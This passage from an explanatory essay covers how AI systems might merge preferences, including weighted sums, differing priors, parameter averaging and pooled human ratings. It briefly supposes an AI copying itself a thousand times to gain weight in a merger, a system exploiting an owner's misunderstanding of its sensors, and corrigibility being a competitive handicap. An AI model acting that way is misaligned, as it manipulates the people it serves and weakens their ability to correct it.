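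A note at the end of the message adds that the new AI should also use a linear combination of the original AIs' priors. Gilboa and colleagues had derived this separate averaging of beliefs and tastes in 2004, and it can go against what both AIs want. For example, if Alice and Bob were AIs, a successor with equal weights would split the cake, although both would prefer one that settled their bet. AIs that merge to get as much as possible from cooperation, judged by their own beliefs, would therefore give their successor weights that shift with the evidence, or settle their bets before merging, instead of building the successor that Dai describes.

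*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post, argues that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so preserving today's legal institutions would probably not protect us. This responds to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people could live safely among much more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. The post adds that an AI that allows people to shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so this safety feature would be a handicap if merging is an advantage in competition.

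Both conclusions depend on merging being easy. Critics later pointed out that current AIs can't merge in this way and that the ability may develop gradually. A merger can also leave one party with the power to ignore the other. Countries and married couples often put up with some inefficiency so that each side keeps some power. AIs could reduce the risk by building their successor where both can watch and transferring their resources in stages. But they would still need to verify what it will pursue, which is hard if it is a neural network whose goals nobody can read from its design.

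### The case for a weighted sum

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, defended the weighted sum using the same geometry that underlies the policy theorem. The AIs may also need a tie-breaker, because several policies can have the same weighted sum.

A participant in a later discussion objected that the argument doesn't account for different priors or *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about what follows from information one already has. It is then unclear what the merged utility function would look like, or whether the merged AI would maximise expected utility at all. The geometric argument still holds if only the priors differ, but the weights must then shift with the evidence, as the policy theorem shows. Another participant, who had doubted the weighted sum for other reasons, came to accept that AIs with the same priors and unlimited reasoning might agree on fixed weights.

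One of those other reasons was that one goal may become much easier to achieve. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and they agree to count each paperclip and each staple equally. If someone then invents a machine that gets ten times as many paperclips from a tonne of steel, the successor will make only paperclips. This is no objection if both AIs knew that either product might benefit from such an invention, agreed about the chances, and valued each extra item as much as the last, because they had then accepted a fair gamble. If they disagreed about which product would benefit, they had made a bet like Alice and Bob's.

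*Gains from trade*, a LessWrong post, also recommends that agents who meet put their utilities on a common scale, add them, and both maximise the sum. On this scale, an agent's utility is 0 if there is no deal and 1 if the agent controls all of the other's decisions as well as its own. The post's example is a deal between a galactic republic and a slug that owns one leaf. The republic could gain at most a leaf from controlling the slug, so a leaf's worth of benefit to the republic counts as much as a galaxy's worth to the slug. The powerful party therefore dominates the sum, and according to the post, it would not accept the deal otherwise.

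The scale can also leave one agent with nothing because of a tiny factual disagreement. Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI each own a mine with 100 tonnes of ore, and each values ore in proportion to the amount it gets. The paperclip AI estimates the other's mine correctly, but the staple AI thinks the paperclip AI has 101 tonnes. A tonne then counts for 1/100 as paperclips and 1/101 as staples, so all the ore goes to paperclips. A commenter on the post found the same problem when one agent really is slightly richer, since that agent gets everything. The post argues in defence that agents who don't know whom they will meet can expect to win as often as they lose. Another commenter replied that most agents have a rough idea of how they compare with likely partners.

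### Beliefs that change through computation

The policy theorem assumes that members are perfect Bayesians, but neither people nor computers are. Critch pointed out to Filan that a perfect Bayesian would need unlimited computation.

Suppose two AIs plan to share an encryption system that is secure only if a certain thousand-digit number is prime. One AI assigns a 90% probability to the number being prime, and the other assigns 10%. A perfect Bayesian would know whether it is prime, so the theorem doesn't cover this disagreement. A designer could treat the result of a primality test as an observation, which would multiply or divide the ratio of the AIs' weights by 9. This works for a test that both AIs expected and whose results they had assigned probabilities to.

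Most reasoning doesn't produce a result to which the AIs had already given probabilities, so it provides no number by which to multiply their weights. For example, one of the AIs might give each of two factory designs a 60% chance of being the cheapest, then notice that they can't both be, and lower each to 50%. A merged AI does this kind of reasoning whenever it makes a plan. If it did count some results as evidence, its choice of what to calculate first would affect which AI's weight rose.

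Thinking can also change what people consider fair. Critch's example was the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose rules for society without knowing who they will be in it. Someone who tries this may decide that an arrangement is unjust without learning any new facts. The theorem keeps each member's utility function fixed, so it can't represent an owner who changes their mind in this way.

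### Different descriptions of the same world

The theorem requires all members' models to share the same observations, which is harder to achieve than it sounds because two owners can use the same word for different things.

Suppose two hospitals share a monitoring system. Both expect 60% of patients to have a raised heart rate and 10% to panic, and both think everyone who panics has a raised heart rate. The first hospital calls any raised heart rate "distress", and the second calls only panic "distress", so they predict distress in 60% and 10% of patients respectively. If the system records distress in the broad sense, each patient recorded as distressed multiplies the ratio of the first hospital's weight to the second's by 6, and each patient recorded as not distressed multiplies it by 0.44. After ten patients, six of them with a raised heart rate, the ratio has grown by a factor of about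 1,800, although the hospitals never disagreed about any patient.

Recording heart rates instead of distress would solve the problem here. Two AIs that want to merge may find this kind of problem harder to notice, because their models can rely on categories that neither they nor their designers have words for.

### Evidence that the system can influence

The theorem allows for an agent whose actions affect what it sees. If Alice and Bob both know that every cake looks red under a red lamp, they both predict red when the lamp is on, so the robot learns nothing about whom to favour.

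But suppose Bob thinks the lamp has no effect. The robot could switch it on and then give the cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice is now certain she will win, so she expects 30 instead of 27. Bob still expects 27 because he gives green a 90% chance. The lamp makes Alice better off and Bob no worse off by their own beliefs, so settling the bet with the lamp off is no longer Pareto optimal.

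An agent that makes every available ex ante improvement will set up a bet that an owner who misunderstands its equipment is likely to lose. The theorem assumes that Bob has heard what Alice thinks about the lamp and still disagrees. In practice, he may never have considered the question. An owner with better engineers could win many such bets against one who knows less about the system's sensors.

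### Owners who go on acting

Critch and Russell leave for future work the case of owners who keep some control over the system after they build it. Owners can also change the events they have bet on. In the earlier example with the delivery robot, Alice gave ice a 60% chance each morning and Bob gave it 50%. If Bob secretly salts the road every night, each clear morning multiplies Alice's relative weight by 0.8, and after ten clear mornings it falls to about a tenth of its starting value. The models could allow for salting, but each owner would then have to predict what the other will do, which depends on how the robot treats them.

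An owner who expects to lose can also try to stop the system. In the discussion under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, one participant warned that people might study an AI's design and try to shut it down if they found that it would treat them badly. The participant proposed explicitly designing the AI so that it doesn't make such people worse off than they would be without it, which Pareto optimality alone does not guarantee.

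The set of members can change too. The post applies Harsanyi's theorem to a fixed population because otherwise people would have an incentive to create, destroy or modify others to get a more favourable sum. An AI could easily do this, for example by making a thousand copies of itself before joining a merger that gives every AI equal weight.

### Haggling instead of merging

AIs that stay separate might reach efficient agreements through trial and error. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* is a proposal for agents that play the same game many times and may have different priors. An ordinary Bayesian can learn to predict another agent only if its prior gives some probability to how that agent behaves. In general, an agent can't represent everything that another agent of equal complexity might do. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this problem by using hypotheses that describe some aspects of the other's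 behaviour and leave the rest open, much as Bewley's agents use a set of probabilities instead of one.

Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses and acts on one until events contradict it, then moves to another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent begins with hypotheses that would let it exploit the other. These soon fail, and the agents gradually lower their demands until both agents' demands can be met. Some hypotheses work like passwords. They predict that, after a particular sequence of moves, the other agent will cooperate as long as the first agent does. If both agents have enough of these hypotheses, they may settle into cooperation.

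Different priors also affect the outcome here, but greater accuracy doesn't help an agent. An agent with slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses than the other lowers its demands sooner, so it may let the other exploit it in some rounds. If the priors are very different, both agents will most likely defect forever.

The proposal is still an informal sketch. Its developers prove that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true and the agent is patient enough, it will do about as well as that hypothesis guarantees. They only conjecture that two agents will usually reach a Pareto-efficient outcome. Their model leaves out hypotheses that involve chance, and it assumes that agents can recover from any mistake, which isn't true against an opponent who never forgives a betrayal. Because the game is also fixed and each agent knows its own rewards, the proposal doesn't yet cover agents who disagree about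 the outside world, for example about whether a road will be icy.

### Averaging the parameters of neural networks

Engineers also use "merging" to mean averaging neural networks' *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. This differs from combining preferences, and it can fail even when the preferences are identical.

Averaging the parameters of two networks with the same preferences can produce a network that is indifferent to everything. Suppose a small network calculates the utility of x as its distance from zero. It has two units, each of which multiplies x by a parameter and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. With parameters of 1 and −1, one unit handles positive numbers and the other handles negative ones. A second network with parameters of −1 and 1 gives the same utility for every x. But the averages of the parameters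 are 0 and 0, so the merged network gives every x a utility of 0.

This problem is less likely when the networks began as copies of one network and were then trained a little further, but the result still depends on how they store what they have learned. Suppose two networks represent Ann and Bob, who give the state R probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. They evaluate the act "Ann's prize if R", where the prize is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob. If each network has one parameter for the probability and another for the utility, averaging makes both parameters 0.5, and the merged network values the act at 0.25. This is the same value as pooling beliefs and tastes separately. If each network stores only the product of probability and utility, the merged network averages 0.9 and 0 to get 0.45, which is the same as adding Ann's and Bob's expected utilities with weights of one half. Someone who averages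 parameters may therefore get either rule, or neither, without having chosen it.

### Beliefs and values in human ratings

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train AI systems on human feedback. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that alignment theory and practice mostly treat human values as preferences. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a model learns to score the preferred answers higher. Developers then train the AI to produce high-scoring answers.

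A rater's comparison of two answers doesn't show why the rater preferred one. One rater may mark down an answer because she thinks it is false, and another because he finds it rude. If the first rater is wrong about the facts, the AI should probably not defer to her, but the second rater's taste can't be wrong in that way. When all the raters want a true answer but disagree about what is true, their ratings amount to a vote on the facts.

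Pooled ratings can also contain spurious unanimity. Suppose an AI recommends that a town build a bypass. One rater wants more visitors and is 90% sure that the bypass will bring them. Another wants fewer visitors and is 90% sure that it will keep them away. Each values the change they want at 1 and the opposite change at −1, and would pay 0.1 towards the cost. Both therefore value the bypass at 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7 and prefer this answer to one that advises against building. A model trained on their comparisons will learn that everyone likes the recommendation. Yet if the bypass is built, one of them will be disappointed, and their utilities will add up to −0.2 whichever of them is right. No shared forecast would make both of them want the bypass.

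To detect such a case, developers would have to ask raters separately what they expect the bypass to do and how they would feel about each result. The AI could then replace the raters' forecasts with better ones and still serve what each rater wants. Developers would also need the forecasts to calculate priority weights, because a preference between two answers doesn't include a probability that later events could test.
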